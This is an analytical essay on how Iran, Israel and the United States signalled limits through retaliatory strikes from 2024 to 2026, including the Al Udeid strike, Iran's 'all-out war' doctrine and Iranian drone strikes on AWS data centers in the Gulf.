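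An invented example shows the problem from the target's side. Two attackers each fire 60 missiles. The first wants a conspicuous reprisal with few consequences and expects the defenses to stop 85% of the missiles. The second wants 30 hits on an air base and expects the defenses to stop half. If the defenses stop 85%, nine missiles land in both cases, and the target may credit the second attacker with restraint when it merely failed. If the defenses stop only half, 30 missiles land, and the first attacker appears to have wanted much more damage than it did.

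A target that mistakes failure for restraint will be unprepared when its rival's missiles improve. Carter and Kagan predicted in April that Iran would learn from its failure, and by October it had dropped the drones and relied more on newer missiles. That change fits their view that Iran was really trying to get through Israel's defenses in April. It would also fit if Iran had held back in April and changed its mind after Israel killed Nasrallah.

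During the crisis itself, though, good defenses help a great deal whatever the attacker intended. A senior American defense official said after the April attack that missile defense gives leaders flexibility in how to respond. The earlier example of the target's choice shows why. With C at 1 and L at 4, the target replied in full once it saw more than a 20% chance that the attacker was expansive. Defenses that would prevent four-fifths of the loss L reduce it to 0.8 and raise the threshold to about 56%. A target that sees a 30% chance of an expansive attacker can then wait, even if the attacker has done nothing to reassure it.

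Israel's restraint in April may have had more to do with the lack of serious damage than with anything Iran signaled. Fetter and Wright cite an analyst's view that serious damage would probably have forced Israel to retaliate more heavily, which could have led to a wider war. White House officials also said afterwards that a successful attack could have caused an uncontrollable regional escalation.

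### A cheap way to fight?

Tallis thinks that strong defenses have created a new kind of confrontation, which is more like bumper cars than a game of chicken. In chicken, both drivers know they may die, and the one more willing to risk it wins. In bumper cars, neither driver expects to be hurt, so at least one is tempted to test how far he can go. Tallis classes April 2024 and the 2025 strike on Al Udeid as bumper cars, and the October 2024 attack as chicken.

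If the game happens only once, Iran can win it with little loss. A spectacular launch satisfies its public and its allies, as long as Israel then claims victory or makes only a small reply. Repetition may favor Iran further. Its government controls the story at home and can blame Western and Arab states for the interceptions, while a successful Israeli defense makes heavy punishment look disproportionate. But Tallis also warns that after enough harmless attacks, Israel may decide Iran can do no better and stop fearing a real fight.

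The argument explains why a state might launch an attack that it expects to fail, but it is less convincing as an account of April. Tallis sorts the cases partly by warning and partly by results, but interception makes results unreliable evidence. The absence of deaths in April is better evidence about the defenses and the quality of Iran's missiles than about which game Iran was playing. Tallis concedes that the attacker may be playing bumper cars without the defender knowing it, and that one missile getting through could force a larger reply.

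Panter stresses in *Missile Defense* that both defenses required extraordinary cooperation. They were also expensive. In October the US Navy fired about a dozen SM-3 interceptors, which cost $10 million to $12.5 million each. The total, roughly $120 million to $150 million, was more than twice the damage that Israelis claimed for, and it excludes Israel's own interceptors. A country that expects to pay this every few months has a good reason to destroy the launchers instead.

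The more serious objection to calling these exchanges bounded is that the second was larger than the first. Perhaps 60 Iranian ballistic missiles threatened Israel in April, and about 165 in October. Israel hit one radar near Isfahan in April, then five air defense sites, missile bases and factories in October. Both sides still used less force than they could have. But the April exchange did not stop Israel from killing Nasrallah, or Iran from avenging him, and after October Iran had fewer radars to defend itself in a third round. According to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), Israel had been preparing the battlefield since the first exchanges of 2024 by targeting Iran's most sophisticated air defenses. When Israel went to war in June 2025, it kept air superiority over Iran until the ceasefire.

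## For whom was the Al Udeid strike of 2025 staged?

The United States joined Israel's war against Iran on its tenth day by bombing three nuclear sites. Iran responded the following evening by firing missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. The missiles killed and injured nobody, and a ceasefire began the next morning. Iran had two main audiences, its own public and President Trump, and it needed to give them different impressions. Qatar says it never agreed to let Iran stage the strike on its territory.

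### What Washington told Tehran

American bombers and submarines attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan early on 22 June, Iranian time. The preventive strike was meant to keep Iran from becoming able to build a nuclear weapon, and Washington tried to show that it wanted nothing more. Ammon News' *US officials* reports that two senior Pentagon officials told CBS News the United States had contacted Iran on 21 June to say that it planned no other strikes and no effort at regime change.

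An Iranian official gave the website Amwaj Media much the same account, according to The New Arab's *US reportedly assured Iran that strikes on nuclear sites were a 'one-off'* (2025). He said Washington had promised, before the bombs fell, that the strike would be a "one-off". Since two enemies described the same assurance, Washington very likely gave it. The timing is less certain, because the official also claimed that Iran had evacuated the sites and moved most of its enriched uranium, and an early warning made that claim easier to believe.

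Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly called the scope of the US attack on Iran "intentionally limited" and added, "That's the message we're sending", according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. officials detail Iran bombing raid, noting ‘limited’ attack for now*. Secretary of State Rubio combined the assurance with a threat, saying that Washington had no further operations planned "unless they mess around", as Stewart and Ali reported in *US operation against Iran not aimed at regime change, Trump administration says*.

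Trump was less consistent. On the night of the bombing he threatened to hit other targets if peace did not come quickly. On Sunday he asked on social media why there wouldn't be a regime change, which Boak and Pesoli (2025) observed seemed to contradict his officials. His press secretary said he was "simply raising a question". But only Trump could keep or break the American promise, so Iran had reason to give his question more weight than Hegseth's briefing.

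Even if Iran believed Washington had finished, it was still at war with Washington's ally Israel, which was still bombing it. *Iran launches limited retaliation to U.S. attack on nuclear sites* (Rising, Gambrell and Lidman, 2025) reports that on 23 June Israel struck the gate of Tehran's Evin prison, which holds political prisoners, and the headquarters of the force that had put down recent protests. Israeli officials denied that they wanted to topple Iran's government.

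### A warning to an empty base

Iran notified the United States of its retaliatory strike through two diplomatic channels hours beforehand, a senior regional source told Reuters, according to Iran International's *No US casualties reported after Iran's attack on Al-Udeid*. A regional diplomat told The Jerusalem Post that Israel then also learned the expected time and target. If these accounts are right, Iran gave more detail than in 2020, when it did not name a base.

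Little was left to hit at Al Udeid when Iran struck. Satellite images showed that the unsheltered American aircraft had left by 17 June, days before the United States bombed Iran, according to *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (Parry, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). *Iran's Attack On US Air Base In Qatar Highly Symbolic* (Sharifi, 2025) puts the number removed at around 40. A Qatari general said that only the Qatari personnel defending the base had stayed behind, according to *Qatari, US air defences defeat Iranian ballistic missile attack* (Binnie).

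Iran therefore gave up less by warning its enemy than it would have if the runways had been full. But those satellite images were for sale, and Iran had bought similar ones in 2020, so it probably knew the aircraft were gone. It could have looked for a fuller target in Iraq or elsewhere in the Gulf. Its choice of Al Udeid is at least as good evidence of restraint as the warning.

### One missile for each bomb?

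Qatar's military detected the first missiles at about 7:30 p.m. Ali Akbar Ahmadian, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, claimed that Iran had fired one missile for each bomb the United States had dropped. Trump put both numbers at 14.

Schelling would have recognized Iran's 14 missiles for 14 American bombs as a reply in kind, which lets both sides agree that they are even. But that count leaves out the Tomahawk cruise missiles that the United States also fired, and Qatar's military reported 19 Iranian missiles, not 14. The number 14 could still help to end the exchange because Trump accepted it.

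The accounts of the damage differed even more.

| Source of the account | Missiles fired | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, 23 June | 14 | 13 intercepted; one "set free" because it threatened nothing |
| Qatar's military, 23 June | 19 | 18 intercepted; one landed in the base and caused no losses |
| Iran's security council, after the attack | One per American bomb | Base "smashed" |
| Trump, 3 July | 14 | All shot down |
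| Pentagon, 11 July | No figure | One hit, with minimal damage |

The Associated Press published an analysis of satellite images showing that a dome covering American satellite communications equipment at Al Udeid was standing on the morning of 23 June and gone two days later. *Pentagon acknowledges Iran's attack on Qatar air base hit dome* (Gambrell, 2025) reports that the Air Force had announced the installation of the $15 million system in 2016. Hours after the analysis was published, the Pentagon's spokesman confirmed that a ballistic missile had hit the dome, though he said the base remained fully operational.

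Trump was wrong to say on 3 July that every missile had been shot down, and probably wrong to say on 23 June that the remaining one was harmless. If the defenders deliberately let it through, they misjudged where it would land. Iran's account was also wrong, since the images show the rest of the base largely untouched.

The size of the salvo is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. Israel had destroyed many of Iran's launchers, and Iran had managed to fire only six or seven missiles at Israel the previous night. Parry and colleagues say it was unclear how badly Israel had damaged Iran's short-range missiles, which can reach Qatar but not Israel. Iran may have had many more of these available, or it may have been presenting a shortage as restraint.

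### What each audience saw

Face-saving retaliation often depends on the public at home believing the damage was greater than the enemy believes it was. Suppose, on an invented scale of harm from 0 to 10, that Iranians would feel avenged by anything above 4 and Trump would retaliate for anything above 2. If everyone knows the true figure, no strike can satisfy both. But if the true figure is 1, Trump knows it, and Iranians believe it is 6, the exchange can stop.

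Iran's government worked hard to promote the second belief. State television announced the attack with martial music and a caption calling it "a mighty and successful response". The Revolutionary Guards described it as destructive and powerful. Three days later the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said Iran had "delivered a hand slap to America's face", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Iran's supreme leader makes first public statement since ceasefire* (2025). An internet shutdown had made it hard for Iranians to compare these claims with foreign reports.

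Iran warned Washington in advance, fired as many missiles as the US had dropped bombs, and caused no casualties. Just before the explosions, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, wrote that Iran was not seeking war but would not leave the attack on it unanswered. In Prothom Alo's *How Iran's 'telegraphed' strikes on Qatari soil paved way to Israel truce*, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the strike "calibrated and telegraphed" to avoid American casualties and leave both sides a way out.

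Iran's security council told Qatar that the strike had posed no danger to a "friendly and brotherly country". Iran said that the base lay outside populated areas, and Pezeshkian expressed regret to the emir the next day. But the other Gulf states that host American forces had also just seen Iran carry out a threat it had made months earlier, when Iranian officials told Qatar that an American attack on Iranian soil would make such bases legitimate targets.

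Israel is harder to explain as an audience for the strike. Parry and colleagues think Iran wanted to restore its ability to deter Israel as well as the United States. Israel saw that Iran was willing to fire at an American base, but also that Iran had taken care not to hurt anyone there. That care gave Israel, which was already bombing Tehran, no obvious reason to stop.

### Should a president thank his attacker?

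Within hours, Trump publicly thanked Iran "for giving us early notice", which he said was why nobody had died, according to CBS News' *Trump says Iran gave "early notice" about counterstrikes on U.S. base*. He also called the attack "very weak" and said that Iran had now "gotten it all out of their 'system'", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump says Iran warned US before missile strike on base in Qatar*.

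By thanking Iran for its warning, Trump showed that he had received it and counted it in Iran's favor. He also gave Americans a reason to accept that he would not hit back. The thanks would have made it awkward for him to call the attack an outrage the next day, and they probably helped end the exchange that night.

They also revealed that the strike was a performance. Iranians who had just watched a mighty blow on television could learn from the target that Iran had given advance warning. In the invented example, their estimate of the harm might fall from 6 toward 1, and the government would again be under pressure to prove itself. Israel had avoided this risk by staying silent after its Isfahan strike.

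Trump went much further at a rally in Iowa on 3 July. TRT World's *'They called me'* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Iranians had telephoned him, asked to take 14 shots and proposed one o'clock, and that he had told them to go ahead. "We emptied the fort", he said. The hour is roughly right for Washington, where it was about 12:30 when the first missiles appeared. The rest is doubtful, because Reuters' source described diplomatic channels, not a call to the president, and the aircraft had left before the American strike that Iran was answering.

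By then the ceasefire had held for more than a week, so the joke was less dangerous than it would have been on 23 June. An earlier quarrel had shown how the two stories could conflict. After Khamenei's speech about the slap, Trump said he had saved him from "a very ugly and ignominious death" and had stopped working on lifting sanctions, according to The Irish Times' *Trump says he saved ayatollah from ‘very ugly’ death* (2025). It isn't clear how serious that work was. If it was serious, Iran lost something it badly wanted from Washington because of a speech Khamenei gave partly to satisfy Iranians.

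### Qatar's objection

The New York Times, citing anonymous Iranians, reported that Iran had coordinated the attack with Qatari officials, according to TRT World's *Iran gave prior warning to Qatar before attacking US base*. Qatar denies this. *How Qatar defused Iran's attack on the largest US-run base* quotes its foreign ministry spokesman, Majed al-Ansari, who said that Doha had received intelligence from Washington but no warning directly from Iran. He said "I would not put my daughter under missiles" for a political outcome.

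Al-Ansari exaggerated when he called the attack a complete surprise. He said elsewhere that the first warning of missiles came that morning, and Qatar closed its airspace before they arrived. But a government can expect an attack without agreeing to it. Another Qatari official said that Iran's preparations might have been a feint, and that the target became clear only about an hour beforehand. Iran also had reason to suggest that Qatar had consented, because that would make it look less like a state that bombs its neighbors, and Qatar had reason to deny helping another country bomb its own territory.

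The attack harmed Qatar in any case. In *Qatar tells of huge cost of Iranian missile attack* (Porter, 2025), al-Ansari says that it was "not harmless". Qatar closed its airspace for more than six hours, its national airline had to divert flights, and the country's reputation for safety suffered. Qatar also used its own Patriot batteries to protect a base that Iran was attacking because of an American decision. That night, Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reserved the right to respond "in a manner equivalent with the nature and scale" of the attack (*Advisor to Prime Minister and Official Spokesperson for Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

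Al-Ansari said Qatari leaders were discussing how to retaliate when Trump called the emir. Trump told the emir that Israel was ready for a ceasefire and asked him to get Iran to agree. The prime minister spoke to Vice President Vance, Qatar's chief negotiator spoke to the Iranians, and about five hours after the attack Trump announced a deal. Al-Ansari said the mediators had to consider national pride on both sides and control the political story so that posturing would not wreck the ceasefire.

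Qatar has reason to complain even if the plan worked. The plan depended on Qatar choosing mediation over retaliation, which Iran had no right to assume. The two main adversaries may see a strike as limited while the country where the missiles land sees it as an unprovoked attack.

### What do people at home punish?

Fearon calls the punishment at home that lets leaders tie their hands "audience costs". In 1994 he argued that democratic leaders probably face higher audience costs, which makes their threats easier to believe. It was less clear whether the idea applied to authoritarian governments such as Iran's, and most of the direct evidence comes from China.

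*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. One described a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. Approval also rose when the government presented restraint now as a path to success later.

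In a separate series of survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) also found that respondents strongly disapproved of empty threats and commitments because they worried about damage to China's international reputation.

How a leader backs down also matters. In 2015, Quek and Johnston gave Chinese respondents a hypothetical conflict with Japan and varied the government's reason for not fighting. As Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, report, four approaches looked able to calm public anger:

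- threatening economic sanctions in place of force
- appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation
- accepting mediation by the United Nations
- stressing what a war would cost the economy

An American military threat was different. It could make the public more hostile and a retreat harder.

Iran's conduct fits these results fairly well. It had promised the United States "serious, unpredictable consequences", which was close to bluster and committed it to no particular scale. Its warning about American bases was more explicit, and it kept its word by hitting one that was nearly empty. It then accepted a ceasefire through Qatar, which may have been easier to present at home than giving in to Trump. His threats and his remark about regime change had angered Tehran further, as expected from Quek and Johnston's last result, yet Iran stopped within a day and a half of that remark.

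But none of these experiments tested a staged retaliation. Respondents judged disputes over islands, not a war in which Israeli strikes had killed at least 950 Iranians by one group's count. Iran's leaders may also worry less about public opinion than about commanders and clerics. Parry and colleagues cite reports that some senior figures were pressing Khamenei to accept a ceasefire, or even planning to sideline him. With that audience, a large retaliation might have been more dangerous than a weak one.

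Governments that manage public anger can use it as a signal too. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that allowing nationalist protests can be informative because they are risky and hard to repress. Chubb (2026) adds in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* that visibly keeping such anger under control can convey an assurance. Iran's control of television and the internet helped it declare victory and stop, but it also made any claim that public opinion had forced it to fire less convincing.

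### Why both stories survived

The most important condition was that nobody died. Trump had warned that he would respond if Iran harmed Americans, and a caption on Iranian television could not have helped him ignore their deaths. Iran made deaths less likely by choosing a base that had been emptied, but it also relied on other countries' interceptors. Qatar's count implies that they stopped about 95% of the missiles. If they had performed only as well as Israel's defenses did in April 2024, two to four missiles would have landed instead of one.

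The damage was also easy to describe in opposite ways. Iran did hit the base, so Khamenei could truthfully say it had been damaged, but the damage was small enough for Trump to deny or dismiss. A photograph of a burning hangar full of aircraft would have made Trump's account much harder to maintain, and clear proof on the first night that every missile had failed might have done the same to Khamenei's.

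Finally, Trump wanted to stop. He had bombed the sites he cared about, and American officials told reporters that he would rather have a deal than another round. Iran and Israel also had reasons to stop, since Iran's missile force was shrinking and Israeli officials expected to reach their goals within days. The ceasefire might therefore have come soon even without the Al Udeid strike, although Iran would have found it harder to accept one without having answered the American bombing.

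The destroyed dome shows how much depended on Trump's wishes. Iran had hit an expensive American military system with a ballistic missile, and a president looking for a reason to continue the war could have announced the loss that evening. But the Pentagon confirmed it only 18 days later, after the pictures were public.

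## Why did Iran say in 2026 that it would treat no strike as limited?

On 23 January 2026, seven months after Iran's strike on Al Udeid, a senior Iranian official said anonymously that Iran would now treat any attack as all-out war, "limited, unlimited, surgical, kinetic, whatever they call it" (Nichols, *Iran will treat any attack as 'all-out war against us'*, 2026). Five days later Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, wrote in Hebrew that "the limited strike is an illusion". He promised an immediate response against the attacker, Tel Aviv and everyone who supported the attack, according to JNS (2026), a news agency that covers Israel.

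In June 2025, by contrast, Iran answered an American raid by firing at a nearly empty base. Massoud (2026), in *Any new US strike on Iran means 'all-out war'*, writes that efforts were also made that month to keep the fighting away from neighboring states and energy infrastructure, but that those limits would probably not apply again. By the time Shamkhani wrote, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts had reached the region.

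### Why refuse to recognize a small attack?

If a state always answers small attacks with small replies, its rival can bear the consequences and keep attacking. The rival can destroy one site this year and another next year without ever doing enough at once to start a war. Schelling discussed this problem as "salami tactics", after a sausage that is cut away one thin slice at a time. The target can try to stop it by announcing that it will treat any strike, however small, as a full-scale attack.

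An invented example shows how this might work. Suppose the attacker gains 3 from a small strike and 10 from a large one. It would lose 1 from a small reply and 12 from a full one.

| Attacker's choice | Result if the target replies in proportion | Result if the target always replies in full |
|---|---|---|
| No strike | 0 | 0 |
| Small strike | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 12 = −9 |
| Large strike | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

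The attacker chooses the small strike if the target replies in proportion, but does best not to strike if the target always replies in full. The attacker can be deterred without being certain of a full reply. If *q* is the probability that a small strike will bring a full reply, the small strike is worth 2 − 11*q* to the attacker, which is below zero once *q* is above about 18%.

The announcement deters the first attacker, but it can lead to a larger strike by an attacker that finds doing nothing unacceptable. Suppose this attacker counts inaction as a loss of 5 because it believes its rival will soon have a nuclear weapon. It would choose a small strike if it expected a proportionate reply. Once it puts the chance of a full reply above 36%, a large strike becomes its best choice.

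If the target has said it won't answer restraint with restraint, the attacker has no reason to spare air defenses or give a warning. A large first strike can also destroy some of the missiles the target would retaliate with, so it is more attractive than it appears in the table.

A target that makes this threat also takes a risk. If a single missile hits one of its radars, it must either start a war it expects to lose or show that it was bluffing. The anonymous official left Iran some room to back down by not saying how it would respond. But he also said that everything in Iran was on high alert, and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote that its forces had "their fingers on the trigger". Iranian crews were on similar alert when one of them shot down Flight 752.

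### From a limited option to the attack of 28 February

Washington debated a limited strike that winter, although Iran had promised to respond in full to any strike, however small. A small strike might have pushed Iran toward a nuclear agreement and left both governments a way to stop. It would also have needed less help from the Gulf states, which mattered because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had refused to let American forces attack Iran from their airspace.

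On 10 February Rasul Sanaeirad, an official in the supreme leader's office, made a more believable version of the threat. He said the enemy might think it could launch a "limited and controlled war", but that such a war could become unlimited and regional, according to Iran International. An attacker that doubts Iran would choose a wide war, as Shamkhani had promised, can still believe Sanaeirad's warning that one might develop regardless of what anyone chose.

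On 28 January, Trump told Iran that the next attack would be far worse than the June raid. He also compared his fleet with the one he had sent to Venezuela, whose president American forces had seized at the start of the month. An Iranian leader could reasonably take the comparison as a threat to himself, and conclude that Iran had little to lose by saying it would treat no strike as limited, since Washington wasn't offering to limit its strikes.

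The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with the defense minister, several top commanders and Shamkhani. The United States soon claimed to have attacked more than 1,000 targets. It isn't publicly known whether Iran's January statements made the attack larger.

Some of the stated aims were limited. A White House spokeswoman later said the operation had destroyed the "conventional shield" around Iran's nuclear program, meaning its missiles, weapons factories and navy, in a statement quoted by Swan, Schmitt and Bergman in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*. A campaign against such targets can end once they are destroyed. But when Trump announced the attack, he also urged Iranians to take over their government after the bombing. Together with the killing of Khamenei, that made the attack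 far from limited by any measure.

In an interview summarized in Fakti.bg's *Trump*, Trump said he had deliberately left Iran's power system, its factories and all but one of its major bridges largely intact. He offered no new evidence for this. Even if it is true, such restraint was unlikely to reassure a government whose leader had just been killed.

Iran's reply was much broader than its brief strikes on one or two bases in 2020 and 2025. It sent waves of missiles and drones against Israel and American bases across the region, restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and hit civilian sites, including data centers. At least three American service members died in the opening days. Iran damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at American installations in eight countries during the first four months, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report cited by La Nouvelle Tribune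 (2026).

Iran's reply to this attack is weak evidence that it would carry out its January threat to treat even a small attack as total. The attack was enormous, and almost any government would have replied with everything it could. The smaller American strikes after the April ceasefire are a better test.

### Did Iran's earlier restraint invite the attack?

The official's phrase "this time" suggests that Iran regretted its restraint in 2025. Araghchi likewise said that lessons from that war would help Iran respond "more strongly, rapidly and profoundly". Both statements imply that the United States and its allies had taken Iran's mild responses for weakness and chosen to confront Iran again.

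There is some evidence for this. Trump called Iran's strike on Al Udeid "very weak" on the night it happened. In January 2026 he cited the American raid of the previous June as a model for what he might do next. Iran's response to that raid had done little harm, and he might have hesitated longer over a second attack if it had done more.

However, a state may reply mildly because it chooses restraint or because it has run short of missiles. If American planners expected little retaliation from Iran in 2026, they may simply have counted the launchers it had left after Israel's attacks. Israel had also weakened Iran's air defenses, which made a large campaign easier regardless of how Iran had behaved.

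The timing also suggests causes unrelated to Iran's attack on Qatar. Mass protests spread across Iran from 28 December, and on 5 January Trump threatened to hit the government "very hard" if it killed protesters. The government killed thousands of people. Iran's official toll was 3,117 dead, including security forces, while the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had counted 6,373 by 28 January. The crackdown gave Trump a new grievance, and the protests may have led him and Israel to think the government could fall.

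The protests may also explain why Iran refused to treat any strike as limited. Under the earlier rule, a target should be readier to reply in full the more it would lose by wrongly holding back. If a few bombs on police headquarters could help an uprising succeed, Iran's leaders stood to lose power. They would not have seen such a strike as small, even if Washington did, so the January statements may have been sincere as well as tactical.

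The 2020 case also counts against the idea that restraint reliably invites attack. After Iran struck Ain al-Asad, more than five years passed before the United States bombed Iranian territory. The next attack came only eight months later, and something besides Iran's mild reply must explain the shorter gap.

The best evidence in favor of Iran's harder line comes from August, after Iran had shown what a wide war would involve. Trump said he had canceled new strikes at the urging of Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to AP's *Trump says Gulf leaders' input weighed heavily in decision to hold off* (2026). He called the planned strikes the "biggest attack since World War II". Press Trust of India's *Trump claims Gulf allies urged him to halt Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the Saudi crown prince had warned him that more bombing could lead to attacks on America's allies.

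The Gulf states had feared this in January too, and their fear hadn't stopped Trump in February. By August Iran had fired thousands of missiles and drones at them. The damage probably made Iran's threats more believable than any statement could. But Trump also mentioned requests from Iranian officials and a possible deal, and only he knows how much each reason mattered.

On this evidence, Iran's restraint in 2025 probably led Washington to expect weaker retaliation for another attack, though Washington attacked mostly for other reasons. If so, a harsher reply in June 2025 might have deterred the war of 2026, but it might also have provoked a larger American attack the same week, when Iran had few launchers left.

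### How limits came back

Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire in April, then tested it repeatedly. On 7 May American aircraft hit military sites in southern Iran and Tehran after Iran had targeted American warships. Washington called the strikes self-defense, and the ceasefire survived. In June the two governments signed a memorandum giving them 60 days, with a possible extension, to agree on limits to Iran's nuclear program and an end to American sanctions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*.

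Attacks resumed on 25 June, when an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz. The next day the United States struck Iranian missile, drone and radar sites, as Sampson reported in *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites* (2026). After several days of strikes and counterstrikes, an American official said both sides had agreed to stop, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* adds that the two sides would meet again and let ships pass safely.

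These episodes are close to the case Iran had described in January. American forces carried out small attacks on Iranian soil, and Iran did not treat them as the start of an all-out war. By then it had already fought one and lost much of its leadership, so its caution may be weak evidence of what it would have done in January. But American planners now had two examples in which Iran had not replied in full.

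The June agreement lasted only a few weeks. In July, after the two sides disagreed about who controlled the strait, the truce collapsed and the United States reimposed a naval blockade on Iranian ports. By late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the deal on its original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

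Trump then adopted what Altman (2026), in *Iranian Oil Tankers In The Cross Hairs Of New U.S. Campaign*, calls a "tanker-for-a-tanker policy", under which American forces had struck at least two Iranian oil tankers by 2 September. The policy turns Schelling's reply in kind into a standing rule. Iran can predict what it will lose if it attacks a tanker, and has no reason to expect an attack on Tehran in return. But Iran may be willing to accept a loss it can predict. World Israel News' *US, Iran striking each other on a daily basis* (2026) cites a Washington Post count of 37 attacks on vessels in the strait in October.

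### A lull with daily strikes

From early September until mid-November, Iran claimed no attacks on American forces in the Gulf states. The two governments were also talking quietly, as Salem reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). But World Israel News relays an NBC News report, based on two American officials and another source, that the two sides were exchanging attacks almost daily and that the Pentagon did not acknowledge most of its own strikes. The apparent lull was partly due to attacks going unannounced.

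That silence may have helped, as Israel's did after its strike near Isfahan in 2024. But in November Iran began announcing attacks on American radars in Bahrain and giving a public reason for each one.

| Date | Iran's stated reason | What Iran claimed | What others said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | An air attack on a telecommunications tower at Sirik, in southern Iran | It destroyed an early-warning radar | US Central Command: two drones shot down, no damage |
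| 17 November | American drones in Iranian airspace | It hit a radar at Sheikh Isa Air Base | US Central Command: drones intercepted, no damage |
| 21 November | Further violations of its airspace | It hit two Patriot air defense radars | Bahrain: minor damage from debris, and a fire at a civilian industrial site. US officials, later: one Patriot radar destroyed |

The first attack shows the method most clearly. Reuters' *Iran's Guards say they targeted a US early-warning radar in Bahrain* (2026) called the Guards' claim the first of its kind since early September. According to Shafaq News' *IRGC destroys US radar in Bahrain*, the Guards described the attack as "a serious warning" to end American air activity and what they called oil smuggling. They named the offense, chose a military target roughly in proportion to it, and said what behavior would bring more attacks. If Central Command's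 account in Shafaq News' *CENTCOM denies Iran destroyed US radar in Bahrain* (2026) is correct, they also used only two drones.

American denials that Iran had destroyed a radar made it easier for Trump not to retaliate, but they may also have encouraged Iran to try harder. On 17 November American jets hit a missile launch site on Iran's Qeshm Island in what Washington called a defensive strike, and the next day Iran attacked Bahrain and Kuwait again. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that after the attack of 21 November the Guards called Iran's airspace a red line. Officials told Swan and colleagues that Iran did destroy a radar in that attack.

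The target was as ambiguous as the Pakistani radars that India hit in 2025, because a state preparing a larger attack on Bahrain would also want to destroy it. Iran had said that it was aiming at radars, but after the fire at the industrial site, Bahrain accused it of attacking civilians.

Iran's leaders were still threatening to ignore all limits. In their 13 November announcement, the Guards promised a response "without borders" if the attacks continued. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Mohammadreza Naqdi, an adviser in the Guards, said the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had authorized retaliation without geographic limits. Mohsen Rezaei, a senior security official, said that in a new war any base taking part, from West Asia to Europe, would be a legitimate target.

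Rezaei's condition reserves the unlimited reply for a new war, so Iran remains free to answer a damaged tower with two drones. In January Iran had said there was no threshold below all-out war, but by November it was acting as though there was one, without saying where. The newer policy is more believable because Iran no longer has to start a ruinous war over every small attack. But it also makes small attacks less risky for the attacker again, which the January statements were meant to prevent.

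### The state of the limits in December

American officials cited by Swan and colleagues said that by early December 2026 the fighting was at its most intense since the summer. Iranian missiles and drones had struck at least 15 commercial ships in the second half of November. After a decision in late October to respond more forcefully, American aircraft were hitting Iranian air defenses and missile sites along the strait almost every other day. The officials said this had not slowed Iran's attacks.

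Both sides still had reasons to avoid a larger war. Iranian officials privately acknowledged that they couldn't destroy American warships and didn't want another all-out war. The United States was short of some important munitions. But Israeli intelligence thought that many Iranian leaders believed they had the upper hand because American voters would not tolerate a long campaign. If that assessment was right, those leaders may have been mistaking Trump's restraint for weakness. Iran seems to have suspected Washington of misreading Iranian restraint in the same way in 2025.

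In late November Trump told reporters that if the United States acted, it would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, a site connected to Iran's nuclear program. He said he could tell the Iranians this because they could do nothing about it, according to Sky News Arabia. Iran gave up some military advantage when it warned Washington before attacking Al Udeid. Trump, by his own account, was giving up nothing, so Iran could learn from his warning where a strike might begin but very little about how far it would go.

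Israel may not keep to any limits Washington and Tehran have worked out. Prime Minister Netanyahu was pressing for a joint campaign that would include strikes on Iran's energy infrastructure, which Trump says he has spared. Officials had told Trump that Israel might go to war alone. If it did, Iran would have to decide whether the United States had approved the attack, probably while its air defenses were still firing.

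## What did the strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026 communicate?

In the war of 2026, Iran attacked civilian sites that included data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. The first attack on the data centers came on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel opened the war. Iran took several days to say that it had hit them on purpose, and by July it had changed its explanation more than once and greatly lengthened its list of targets. The strikes made it fairly clear that Iran was willing to hurt American companies, but revealed very little about what limits it would observe.

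### What happened to the data centers

The best evidence for the first attack is Amazon's notices to its customers, which IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, "objects" struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates, "creating sparks and fire". Firefighters cut the building's power. The next morning a second group of data centers in the UAE began to fail, and so did one in Bahrain, according to the notices reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Amazon at first described each failure as a "localized power issue". About 36 hours after first reporting trouble, it told customers that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another strike had landed close to one in Bahrain.

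Amazon's admission is strong evidence of the damage, because the company had nothing to gain by telling customers that their data was in a war zone. It is weaker evidence of what Iran was aiming at, since Iran was firing at many places in both countries that week and drones sometimes miss their targets. Still, two direct hits on separate sites and a near miss in a second country are very unlikely to have all been accidental.

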